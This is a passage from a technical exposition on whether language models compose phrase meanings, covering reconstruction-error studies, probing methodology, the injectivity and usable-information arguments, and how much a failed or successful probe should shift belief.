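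One of these functions ignores the object and another ignores the subject. If the researcher used the last token's state as the sentence vector, the two vectors would differ even if the model didn't represent who bites whom, because the last token was "man" in one sentence and "dog" in the other. Reading the state at a full stop avoids this particular problem.

The test excludes only functions that ignore both the order and the grouping of their inputs. Averaging, a * b = (a + b)/2, ignores order but not grouping. If "bites" combines with the object before the subject joins them, "dog bites man" becomes ½ dog + ¼ bites + ¼ man, and "man bites dog" becomes ½ man + ¼ bites + ¼ dog. These vectors are different, so the test doesn't exclude repeated averaging.

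### Predicting the vectors of 823,000 phrases

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) applied tree reconstruction error to language models, using 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text annotated with grammatical trees. They used the trees to split each phrase into two parts. They took the vectors for the parts from the model too, instead of searching for the best ones.

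Liu and Neubig took phrase vectors from the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The vector for a phrase was either the average of its tokens' states or the state of a single token. This was the last token in GPT-2 and, in the other three models, a special token added to the start of every input. They compared six operations for building a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts: adding the two parts, copying the left part, copying the right part, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant term, and a small neural network. They trained the adjustable operations on 90% of the phrases and tested them on 5%, in ten rounds that held out different phrases.

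The weighted sum with a constant, which they call affine, did best in most cases. It has the form

phrase = α₁ × left part + α₂ × right part + β,

where α₁ and α₂ are single numbers. For BERT's special token they were 12 and 20, so the prediction for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham" plus β. Liu and Neubig scored predictions by their cosine similarity to the model's vector, which is 1 if both point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

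These scores were often close to 1. For RoBERTa's special token, the affine operation reached 0.9995, but just copying the left part reached 0.9985. The vectors of such models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so any two have a high cosine similarity. For instance, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second components are opposites.

To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided the average distance between the prediction and the true vector by the average distance between the prediction and the vector of a random phrase. The ratio is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for predictions no closer to the right phrase than to a random one. Some of their results were:

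| Vector | Addition | Left part only | Right part only | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 0.387 | 0.806 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.228 |
| BERT, special token | 0.467 | 0.781 | 0.390 | 0.391 | 0.383 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.450 | 0.842 | 0.243 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa, special token | 0.415 | 0.795 | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.307 |
| DeBERTa, special token | 0.758 | 0.466 | 0.709 | 0.937 | 0.586 |

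The affine predictions for DeBERTa's special token had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 to the true vectors, but they were almost as close to the vectors of random phrases. In the BERT and RoBERTa rows, copying the right part did about as well as the affine operation or slightly worse, even though copying discards the left part and so doesn't combine the two.

The way the trees divide phrases probably explains much of this. Many splits put a short beginning on the left and a long remainder on the right, as in "he" and "said simultaneously, 'I wish they were emeralds'". The right part then contains most of the phrase's words, so the average of its token vectors is close to the average for the whole phrase. This would also explain why longer phrases were easier to predict from averaged vectors, with correlations between length and similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Liu and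 Neubig conclude that an affine operation approximates many phrase vectors well. The results for copying suggest that this is often because the phrase and its right part share so many words.

### Phrases made of the same words

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, had already measured how much shared words can inflate such results. They used 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For instance, "average person" and "ordinary citizen" scored 0.724. If a model's phrase vectors reflect meaning, pairs with higher ratings should have higher cosine similarity. On the full set, the cosine similarities matched the ratings well in all five models they tested, including BERT and RoBERTa.

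Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite orders. "Adult female" and "female adult" had a rating of 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" had only 0.382. On these pairs, the correlation between similarities and ratings was often about zero. It rose when the phrases appeared in Wikipedia sentences, but stayed below 0.3.

Cosine similarity might have been too crude to detect the relevant information, so they also trained a small neural network to predict from two phrase vectors whether the phrases were paraphrases. Its accuracy was very high on ordinary pairs. They then chose pairs that shared exactly half their words, such as "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure", which is a paraphrase, and with "data infrastructure", which is not. Accuracy fell to just above chance (50%), and the best model reached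 only about 60%.

These results don't support operations that ignore word order. Such an operation gives "law school" and "school law" the same vector, but the models' vectors for them may be far apart. The results show that when phrases contain the same words, the distances between their vectors hardly follow people's judgements. A probe that predicts phrase vectors with low error may therefore have captured which words a phrase contains but little about what they mean together.

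Results on an older test seemed more favorable to the models. In this test, the vector for "horse ran" should be closer to the one for "gallop" than to the one for "dissolve", and "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". All the models did well overall, but the test had only four sets of items, and "horse" may be closer to "gallop" than "color" is even without "ran". Yu and Ettinger note that the pattern of results resembled the pattern in their tests that did not control for shared words.

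### Idioms

We can use idioms to test whether phrase vectors represent meanings. A gravy train is an easy way to make money and has nothing to do with gravy or trains. If a model's vector for "gravy train" represents this meaning, an operation that accurately predicts the vector for "graduate student" from its word vectors should do badly on "gravy train". People should then give phrases with larger reconstruction errors lower ratings for how far their meaning follows from their words.

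Andreas found such a relationship in simple word vectors. He trained a model on 250 million words of newspaper text to produce vectors for individual words and for certain pairs of nouns, then used addition to reconstruct the pairs' vectors. The correlation between error and human ratings was −0.34. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" the highest. The model learned a vector for each pair directly, so an idiom's vector could reflect the contexts in which people use it, whereas a transformer has to compute its vector for a phrase from the tokens each time.

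Liu and Neubig ran a similar test on transformers. In earlier datasets, people had tended to rate common phrases as more compositional, so a model could match the ratings just by being sensitive to frequency. Liu and Neubig therefore paired each idiom with phrases of the same grammatical structure and similar frequency. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated the compositionality of 1,001 phrases on a scale from 1 to 3.

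The correlations between these ratings and the similarity of predicted and actual vectors ranged from about −0.05 to 0.19. When Liu and Neubig used this similarity to pick out the idiom in pairs of an idiom and a matched phrase, the best accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also compared each phrase's vector with the vectors of its parts. Raters thought that "gas" contributed more than "noble" to the meaning of "noble gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to its vector for "noble". Across models, the phrase vector was closer to the part that people considered more important in only 44% to 53% of cases.

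The models may treat idioms too literally, in which case accurately predicting the vector for "gravy train" from its parts is evidence that the vector lacks the figurative meaning. But the similarity score also depends on things other than meaning. In most of the models, longer phrases among the 1,001 tended to have higher scores, with correlations of up to 0.45, whereas human ratings had almost no relationship with length. The weak correlations between the scores and the human ratings are therefore poor evidence about how the models understand idioms, but they are evidence against using the score to measure how compositional a phrase's meaning is.

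### Tensor products and unknown trees

Some accounts that distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" make further predictions that can fail. On a tensor product account, the difference between the two sentences is

(dog − man) ⊗ (subject − object).

If the subject and object roles had the same vector, the difference would be zero, and the account would fail for the same reason as addition. If they have different vectors, the account makes a stricter prediction. Because the verb cancels out, "dog sees man" and "man sees dog" must differ by exactly the same vector as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

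McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, tested this kind of account on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They trained a second network to reproduce the first network's vectors by learning vectors for items and roles and combining them with tensor products. On artificial data, this worked well for autoencoders, which turn a sequence into a vector and then reconstruct the sequence from it, whether they processed the sequence from one end to the other or along a tree.

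An autoencoder has to store which item goes where, and tensor products do this well. If tensor products approximate its vectors closely, that is evidence about how it stores a sequence, but not about how it uses what it has stored. Networks trained for other purposes may not need to store as much of this structure. McCoy and colleagues warn that the tasks then used to train sentence vectors might not be enough to produce robust representations of structure.

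All these methods require the researcher to supply a tree, or at least a set of roles. Murty, Sharma and Andreas (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, instead search for the tree that best describes a transformer's computation. In a network that follows a tree, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase, whereas attention lets a transformer's vector for the phrase also depend on the words around it. Their method measures how closely the transformer still behaves like a network that follows some tree. It doesn't require annotated trees or training additional models, and they prove that its score bounds the fit between the transformer and tree-structured networks.

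They found that transformers became more tree-like during training on three different tasks. In some cases, the trees matched those of parsers trained on annotated examples. This is stronger evidence about grouping than a good fit with trees the researcher supplied, because the method could have found other trees. The match does not identify the operation at each branch.

### Reconstruction error and generalisation

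If a model builds its phrase vectors from their parts, it should handle new combinations of those parts better. Murty and colleagues found that more tree-like models did better on tests of this kind of generalisation. Andreas's results with artificial languages were more mixed. He trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sent a short string of characters to describe two objects, such as a green square and a blue triangle, and the listener had to work out their attributes. He left one third of the possible pairs of objects out of training.

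Because addition ignores which attributes belong together, Andreas used the operation Aθ + Bθ′, where A and B are adjustable matrices. Languages with a lower reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training performance and performance on new objects (r = 0.50). But they also tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw, which is easy to reconstruct but useless to the listener, so a low error is informative only if the vectors also distinguish the inputs.

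An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, studied the same question in small transformers that learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk" into sequences of actions. Like Liu and Neubig, they took the vectors of an expression's parts from the model. They then fitted an operation that predicts the vector of the whole expression from those of its parts. Their measure, homomorphism error, is the average distance between the predicted vector and the model's own vector for the expression. They averaged the results for operations that were linear maps, bilinear maps and neural networks.

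An and Du inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands, and tested the models on longer commands without them. As they added more of these words, the error for modifiers like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, though accuracy varied by only about five percentage points. Making the models deeper had little effect on the error or the accuracy.

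An and Du then added the modifier error to the training objective. The error fell, and accuracy on longer commands improved (p = 0.023). They take this as evidence that more compositional vectors cause better generalisation.

This is hard to accept because of how they define the vector of a combined expression. In the added objective, the vector for "jump twice" is the average of the states for "jump" and "twice", and the operation receives these same two states as its inputs. An operation that averages its inputs would therefore have no error, whatever the model had learned. The added objective may have helped in some other way, for example by making the states more regular. Testing whether the model builds the phrase from its parts would require a vector for "jump twice" that is not defined in terms of those parts, such as the state at a later token.

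### Merging tokens inside the model

The studies above compare vectors that a model has already computed. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) instead change the vectors during the computation. Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, replaces the states of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, which the remaining layers then process. If the model has already formed a stable unit for the word or phrase, merging its tokens should do little harm.

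In Aljaafari and colleagues' main task, a model reads a definition followed by "is called a" and has to produce the word, such as "dog". They merged tokens by taking the mean, the sum, or the largest value in each component, or by keeping only the last token's state. They tested each model only on items it had answered correctly, so accuracy before merging was 100%. Merging words in Llama 3 8B by taking the mean reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points at the start of the network, 5.9 points a quarter of the way through, 3.4 at three quarters and 1.8 at the end.

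Merging whole phrases did far more damage. In Qwen2.5 3B, it had the following effects at the same four depths:

| Method | Start | One quarter | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −94.4 | −89.9 | −74.7 | −62.2 |
| Last token only | −89.2 | −88.2 | −39.9 | −2.4 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the models spread the work of building phrases across the whole network rather than doing it step by step at particular layers. They suggest this is because training rewards only the final prediction, so early layers can pass on information about individual tokens for later layers to combine.

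The last column of the table suggests another explanation for part of the damage. At the end of the network, no layers remain that could use a phrase as a unit, and the model computes its answer from the final position. Taking the mean mixes other tokens' states into that position, while keeping the last token leaves it largely intact. This probably explains why the two methods differ so much in that column, and the same mixing could do harm at earlier layers.

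Merging could also fail because it produces vectors unlike those the model normally processes. Aljaafari and colleagues ran several controls for this, using models they had fine-tuned on the task. A quarter of the way through GPT-2 large, accuracy averaged 92.3% when they merged the tokens of each word and 37.0% when they merged random groups of tokens. For Llama 3 3B, the figures were 68.9% and 39.0%. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original length made little difference in most cases. Repeating the merged vector to fill all the original positions reduced accuracy in GPT-2 large to 9.7%.

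These controls indicate that words are better units than random groups, but they do not cover phrases. Without a comparison between phrases and random groups, we can't tell whether the models process phrases as units. Word merging was also a mild change in some models. In GPT-2, for example, it shortened the definitions by only about 3% on average. Finally, the results cover only the items that the models had initially answered correctly, which made up between 3% and 32% of the total, depending on the model and the task.

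Aljaafari and colleagues also report that larger models were more sensitive to merging, but the evidence is uneven. Llama 3 8B was generally less affected than the 3B version in the definition task. It is safer to conclude that, in these models, replacing a phrase's separate token states with their mean greatly reduces performance. A model could still have a compositional vector for the phrase at one position and use the other tokens for other purposes.

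### What a poor fit could mean

An operation may predict phrase vectors badly because of how the words are grouped. Liu and Neubig converted their trees so that each phrase had exactly two parts, and they note that some of the resulting parts are not meaningful units. A researcher can fit the same operation with several groupings and compare the errors, or search for the tree as Murty and colleagues do. Changing the grouping makes no difference when adding fixed word vectors, because (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). A weighted sum does depend on the grouping, since a word's weight changes with its depth in the tree.

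A word's vector may depend on its context. When "ran" is the only input, nothing indicates whether a horse or a colour is running, so its vector may differ from its vector in either phrase. The researcher could take the vector for "ran" from inside the phrase instead, but attention may already have mixed in information about the other word. In a model with attention in both directions, even the sum of the three in-context vectors can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because "dog" has a different vector in each. The elimination by word order therefore applies only to accounts in which each word keeps one vector. Both versions are worth reporting, because vectors from isolated words can make an account look worse than it is and vectors from inside the phrase can make it look better.

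The family of operations may also be too narrow. The affine operation uses the same two weights for every phrase, so it cannot reverse just one component of a noun's vector the way the toy matrix for "fake" did. A neural network can represent such effects, but in Liu and Neubig's data it rarely did much better than the affine operation. This suggests that the narrow family was not the main problem for most of their phrases, though an average over 823,000 phrases could hide large errors on a few unusual constructions. A larger network might also have done better.

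If none of these explanations holds, the model's vectors may not be compositional. Researchers can use the substitution condition to test this without choosing a particular operation. Exact synonyms in a model's vector space are too rare to use, but near-synonyms can rule out some operations. Suppose the vectors for "car" and "automobile" are 0.1 apart, while those for "red car" and "red automobile" are 2 apart. Any operation that produces both phrase vectors must magnify the difference between the nouns by a factor of 20, which excludes every operation that always magnifies differences by less than that, whatever its form. An operation that magnifies them more could still fit, but small changes in a word's vector would then produce large changes in the phrase's vector.

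## What a failed probe excludes and what a successful one leaves open

When a probe fails, the theory under test may be wrong, but so may something else that the researcher took for granted. Suppose that she is testing the account on which a model assigns the roles of helper and helped in "The nurse helped the tourist". She trains a linear probe on the nouns' internal states at layer 8 of BERT, and it does no better than the baselines. Her reasoning has this form:

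1. If the account is true of the model, the linking assumptions hold and the probe is adequate, the probe will succeed.
2. The probe fails.
3. So the account is false of the model, or a linking assumption is false, or the probe is inadequate.

The linking assumptions here are that each noun's role is encoded in that noun's own state at layer 8, and that a flat boundary separates the states of nouns for helpers from those of nouns for the people helped. The probe is adequate if it would find the role there with her data and labels. The argument is valid, but she needs independent reasons to accept the linking assumptions and the probe's adequacy before she can blame the failure on the account.

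Marro's view that failed probes are more informative than successful ones therefore depends on how often probes miss values that a model does compute. One objection is that probes must miss such values all the time, because the information they test for is almost always present.

### The argument that nothing is missing

The mutual information between a property T and an internal state R measures how much R reduces our uncertainty about T:

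I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before we see the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If nurses are helpers in half the sentences, the role of "nurse" has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The whole sentence S determines the role, so I(T; S) is 1 bit.

A model computes its states from the sentence by a fixed function. By the data-processing inequality, no such function can add information about T, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the two are equal for BERT, assuming that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, and with it all the information the sentence carries about the role. The paper considers the assumption mild because there are uncountably many possible vectors and only countably many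 sentences. It concludes that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about BERT.

The paper's experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, whose vectors depend only on the word. Anyone who can recover the word from BERT's state can look up its fastText vector, so BERT's state cannot contain less information about the word's part of speech. Yet in six of 11 languages the probes extracted less of this information from BERT than from fastText, though the difference in Telugu was negligible. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the researchers trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. We can recognise these results as false negatives only because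 we know from theory that BERT's state contains at least as much information as the fastText vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a proof for decoder-only transformers, the common kind in which attention only reaches backwards. They show that these models are almost surely injective, which means that different texts produce different states at the last token. The proof has three steps:

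1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their last states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two texts different states. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the texts collide.
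3. A step of training can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. So the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes smooth components, a limited text length and training steps of moderate size. Nikolaou and colleagues also made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 texts and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

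They then recovered texts from internal states. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, then repeats this for each later token. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the states of GPT-2 Small without error. It needs the states of all the tokens at some layer, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last token's state alone to future work. They conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing".

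This conclusion has two exceptions. A state in a decoder-only model contains nothing about later words, so a value that depends on "Paul" is absent from the state at "loves". A state also cannot determine what the text leaves open, such as which kind of "large horse painting" the writer meant. But neither exception helps the researcher whose probe failed on BERT, where every noun's state can draw on the whole sentence.

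More importantly, the proof guarantees very little about whether the information can be recovered in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that when inverting a model, injectivity ensures a single correct answer, but the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if one can find an inverse function in practice. A failed probe therefore usually shows only that a family of probes could not recover the value, which the state may still contain.

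### What a compositional account can reply

The objection would defeat a compositional account that claimed only that the states contain information about an intermediate value. But most accounts also imply that the model has computed the value and holds it in a form that its later layers can use. A state can contain the information that determines a value without the model having computed it, just as someone can write down "8 − 5" without working out that it equals 3.

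Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this difference a precise form. They measure information relative to a set 𝒱 of permitted predictors:

I_𝒱(R → T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R).

H_𝒱(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer after seeing R. H_𝒱(T) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see R. The usable information is H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R), which equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible predictor. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain everything about the enemy's plans but can't be used until someone decrypts them. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information.

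In the earlier example of grammatical agreement, x and y are 1 for a singular and −1 for a plural subject or verb. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the pair (x, y) and whether the subject and verb agree is 1 bit, because x and y together determine agreement. But the best a linear probe can do is assign each answer a probability of 1/2, so its usable information is 0. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores xy, the linear probe's usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. The hypothesis that the model compares the two numbers and stores the result in a linear format predicts this rise. If a good linear probe finds no rise at any layer, that is evidence against the hypothesis, whatever the states contain in other formats.

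The reply depends on a reason to expect one format rather than another. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) draw on neuroscience, where researchers have used similar methods for decades, and argue that the choice of probe should follow from a stated goal. If the goal is to find out what a model could use, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, recommend a probe with the same form as the part of the model that would have to read the value.

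They applied this to attention heads, the units that carry out attention and the only parts of a transformer that have access to several tokens at once. A head gives each pair of tokens the score

(Khᵢ)ᵀ(Qhⱼ),

where K and Q are matrices of weights. Pimentel and colleagues built a probe of the same form and size, gave it new weights, and trained it to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. At each model's best layer, the probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained network. When they required K and Q to be the same matrix, following earlier work on structural probes, the best result for English was only 23 bits. A researcher who had used only the restricted probe would have underestimated what an attention head can read.

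If a probe of the right form fails despite having enough data, no attention head of that size could have read the value from those states. This excludes accounts on which such a head does so, but not accounts on which other components of the network read the value first, because those components can handle formats that a single head cannot. An account therefore has to specify which part of the model uses the value. If it permits any format and any reader, it cannot be defended against the information argument.

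### Other reasons for a failure, and how to check them

Before probing, the researcher should check that the model understands the sentences, for example by asking it who helped whom. If it answers wrongly, the probe may fail because the model misunderstands the sentences rather than because of how it composes their meaning.

The value may also be at another token or layer. A model might compute the roles at the full stop rather than at the nouns, or represent them in only a few layers. Researchers can check this by probing every token and layer where the architecture allows the value to be, and correcting for the number of tests. If the probe succeeds somewhere unexpected, the original linking assumption was false. The revised assumption then needs to be tested on new sentences, because the researcher chose the location after seeing the results.

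A value can be spread over many numbers in the state. A probe that may use only a few of them can miss it, as could the plots of single units in the arithmetic networks. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, object to such restrictions because a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If we rotate all the vectors in a layer and adjust the weights that read them, the model computes the same outputs, but a value that one number held before may now involve hundreds. They look for probe families that remain the same under any such change of coordinates, and prove that the only ones with a limited number of adjustable weights are the polynomials up to a given degree. (The theorem concerns families in which the sum of two probes is also a probe.)

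A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1. A probe of degree 2 can also use products of numbers in the state, such as xy. On a task that involved agreement between tokens, a simple probe of degree 2 beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points across several sizes of the Pythia model, scored by the probability that the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. A researcher whose linear probe fails can therefore try a probe of degree 2, and then a small neural network. If one of these succeeds, the value is accessible from the state, but the probe may have computed it rather than the model.

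#### Too little data

A small test set makes failures likely even if the value is decodable. In the example with nurses and tourists, the combination split left 40 uses of nouns for the test. If we treat them as independent, the probe has to get at least 26 right for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% will do that only about 32% of the time. With 400 uses, it would reach significance about 99% of the time. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and usually aim for at least 0.8.

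*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimated the statistical power of real probing experiments by drawing many samples from a large dataset. Probes for tense did a little better with BERT's vectors than with GloVe's, which ignore context. The comparison did not have enough power to establish this difference with 1,024 test sentences, but it did with 4,096. The training sets were four times the size of the test sets, so they grew as well.

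Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula that recommends a training set size from the difference found in a pilot study. Halving the difference quadruples the recommendation, so the results are unstable. For BERT and GloVe, pilot studies of different sizes gave recommendations from about 158,000 to 4.6 million sentences. The formula also seems to miscount the possible probes. It assumes that there are 2³² × (D + 1) probes with D + 1 weights, but if each weight can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)^(D + 1). The power simulations do not depend on this count, so they are the better guide.

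The amount of training data matters separately, because a probe may not have learned to read a value that is there. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much information a probe can extract after seeing N labelled examples:

I(R → T | N examples) = H(T | N examples) − H(T | R, N examples).

Here H is the average surprise of a learner who has seen only those examples, so the result can be negative. It was negative with very little data. A learner with access to BERT's vectors predicted the labels worse than one who used only the labels' frequencies, because the probe fitted chance patterns in the few examples. To check whether there are enough examples, a researcher can plot this quantity, or the probe's accuracy, against the number of examples. If the curve is still rising at the end, the researcher does not yet know whether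 the probe fails.

#### Disputed labels

If a fifth of the labels in a two-way task are wrong at random, a probe that reads the value perfectly will score only 80%. Labels can also be consistent but follow a theory that the model doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues point out that their trees follow one scheme for describing grammar, which may have affected their results. The researcher can have several people label each sentence and repeat the test on the sentences they agree on. She can also train the probe on a rival theory's labels. If the probe succeeds with those and fails with hers, the problem with her labels is more than noise, and the result counts against her account.

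#### Positive controls

In a positive control, the researcher knows that the value is present, so a failure can only come from her method. She can create one by planting a value in states from which the probe cannot predict the roles. For example, she can choose a random direction, then move each helper's state a short distance along it and each helped noun's state the same distance the opposite way. If the probe can now predict the planted roles, the data, the code and the training procedure are adequate for a signal of that strength. She can then shorten the distance until the probe begins to fail.

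Zhu and colleagues also calibrated their experiments, in their case by adding random noise of a known strength to the vectors and measuring how many test sentences it took to detect the effect on the probe. For tense in GloVe vectors, 1,024 sentences were enough to detect noise with a variance of 0.1, but noise with a variance of 0.03 required as many as 16,384.

A control is only informative about cases that resemble it. A probe that finds a role planted along a straight line may still miss one stored as a product of two numbers, so the planted value should have the format that the account predicts. Likewise, a probe's success on tense is weak evidence that it would have found who helped whom, because tense is often visible in a single word, whereas the role depends on several.

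### How much a failure should change the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these checks matter. Suppose the rival account is that the model never assigns roles. If this is true, the probe fails with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise succeeds by means of some other cue. If the researcher's account is true, the probe misses the role 5% of the time. Its failure is then

0.9 / 0.05 = 18

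times as probable on the rival as on her account. If she considered the two equally likely at first, she should now give the rival a probability of 18/19, or about 95%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that, although her account is true, the model holds the role in a format that the probe cannot read. In that case it is certain to fail. The probability of failure on her account is now

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335,

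and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.335, or about 2.7. From even odds, this raises the rival's probability only to 73%. If she had thought her account four times as likely as the rival, she should still prefer it after the failure, by about 1.5 to 1.

Running the same probe again on new sentences does not help, because if the probe cannot decode the format, it will fail both times. Two failures have a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 on the rival account and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.302 on hers, so the ratio is still about 2.7. If she tries other probe families and includes good positive controls, she may be able to reduce the 30% doubt about format to 5%. One failure would then favour the rival by about 9 to 1.

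Marro's claim can be tested with the same numbers. Without the doubt about format, a success would favour her account by 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5 to 1, which is weaker than the 18 to 1 from a failure, as he would expect. With the 30% doubt, a success favours her account by 0.665 / 0.1, or about 6.7 to 1, and a failure favours the rival by only 2.7 to 1, so the success is now more informative. In general, if both kinds of error happen less than half the time, a failure is stronger evidence than a success only if the probe misses a real value less often than it succeeds when there is none. Marro's claim therefore holds for experiments in which the researcher has made misses rare, but not for probing in general.

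### What a success leaves open

The 6.7 to 1 ratio applies only against a rival account that makes success unlikely. If another account requires the same value, success is equally probable under both, so it doesn't change their odds. Suppose a probe finds a value for "very old" in "very old house". The model might have obtained this value by applying a general meaning of "very", for example, or by remembering the phrase. It might then combine the value with "house" by addition, by applying a matrix or by looking up a stored answer. The probe's success is compatible with all of these possibilities.

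A probe may also decode a value that is not a step in any of the network's computations. Large networks may have more weights than they need and encode linguistic structure as a side effect. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested this by pruning a trained network, which meant deleting some of its weights, resetting the others to their initial values and training it again. If linguistic structure depended on weights that the network did not need for its main task, a smaller network that performed the task just as well should no longer encode that structure.

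Deleting up to 60% of the weights in RoBERTa and in CoVe, a network trained to translate, did little harm to performance on the main task, and probes for parts of speech, names and grammatical structure still did well. When heavier pruning hurt performance, the probes' scores usually fell too, slowly for parts of speech and faster for the grouping of words into phrases. This is good evidence that spare weights do not explain why the probes succeed. But even in a small network, properties that the network doesn't use can be decodable as by-products of the features it needs for prediction.

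Pimentel and colleagues' probe showed that an attention head could recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's states. But none of BERT's actual heads produced attention weights that closely resembled a tree. This does not prove that BERT ignores the tree, because several heads might each use part of it, and interventions are needed to settle whether BERT uses it.

### Equivalent theories and shared causes

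Several theories might fit the evidence even if we knew everything about a model's outputs. Quine raised this problem for human speakers in 1970, when he distinguished rules that merely fit a speaker's behaviour from rules that guide it. Two sets of rules with the same consequences for every sentence fit equally well. If the speaker cannot state either set, Quine saw no clear sense in claiming that only one of them guides her.

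The difference matters because, as Russin and colleagues point out, compositional rules can explain how people understand new sentences only if people actually use those rules. Evans answered Quine by treating the theories as claims about whether one state or ten cause a speaker to understand the ten "John" sentences. Davies generalized this into the mirror constraint, which requires the causes in the speaker to have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory derives the meanings of several sentences from one entry, a single state in the speaker must help explain her understanding of each. Two theories can assign the same meaning to every sentence and still derive those meanings differently, so at most one of them may satisfy the constraint.

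Decoding provides only part of the evidence this answer requires. If a probe trained on five of the "John" sentences also works on the other five, the model represents John in a common format across them, but there may still be no common cause, as with Davies's grid of compartments.

What a probe can show also depends on which layer it reads. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give the same score to every possible next token for every input, their final-layer states differ only by a reversible linear transformation. The theorem requires that the models' vectors have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. Any linear probe for the final layer of one model then has an exact counterpart for the other. Quine's doubt is justified at that layer, because a linear probe cannot distinguish the two models even if they compute their answers differently. The difference can be found only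 in earlier states, as it was for the algorithms that track a sequence of rearrangements.

Appealing to causes cannot separate every pair of theories. Suppose that in one theory "John" refers to John, and "is sad" applies to him if he belongs to the set of sad things. In another, "John" refers to the set containing only John, and "is sad" applies if that set is a subset of the set of sad things. Both theories have 20 entries and one rule, and their derivations match step by step, so any states in a speaker or a model that satisfy Davies's condition for one theory also satisfy it for the other. No experiment on internal states could then favour either theory, and it is doubtful whether they differ as claims about the model.

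## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

BERT may not use the roles of helper and helped when it predicts a word, even if a probe can read them from its internal states. If BERT does use them, changing the roles in those states should change its output. Researchers test this by editing the states to remove a role or replace it with another.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

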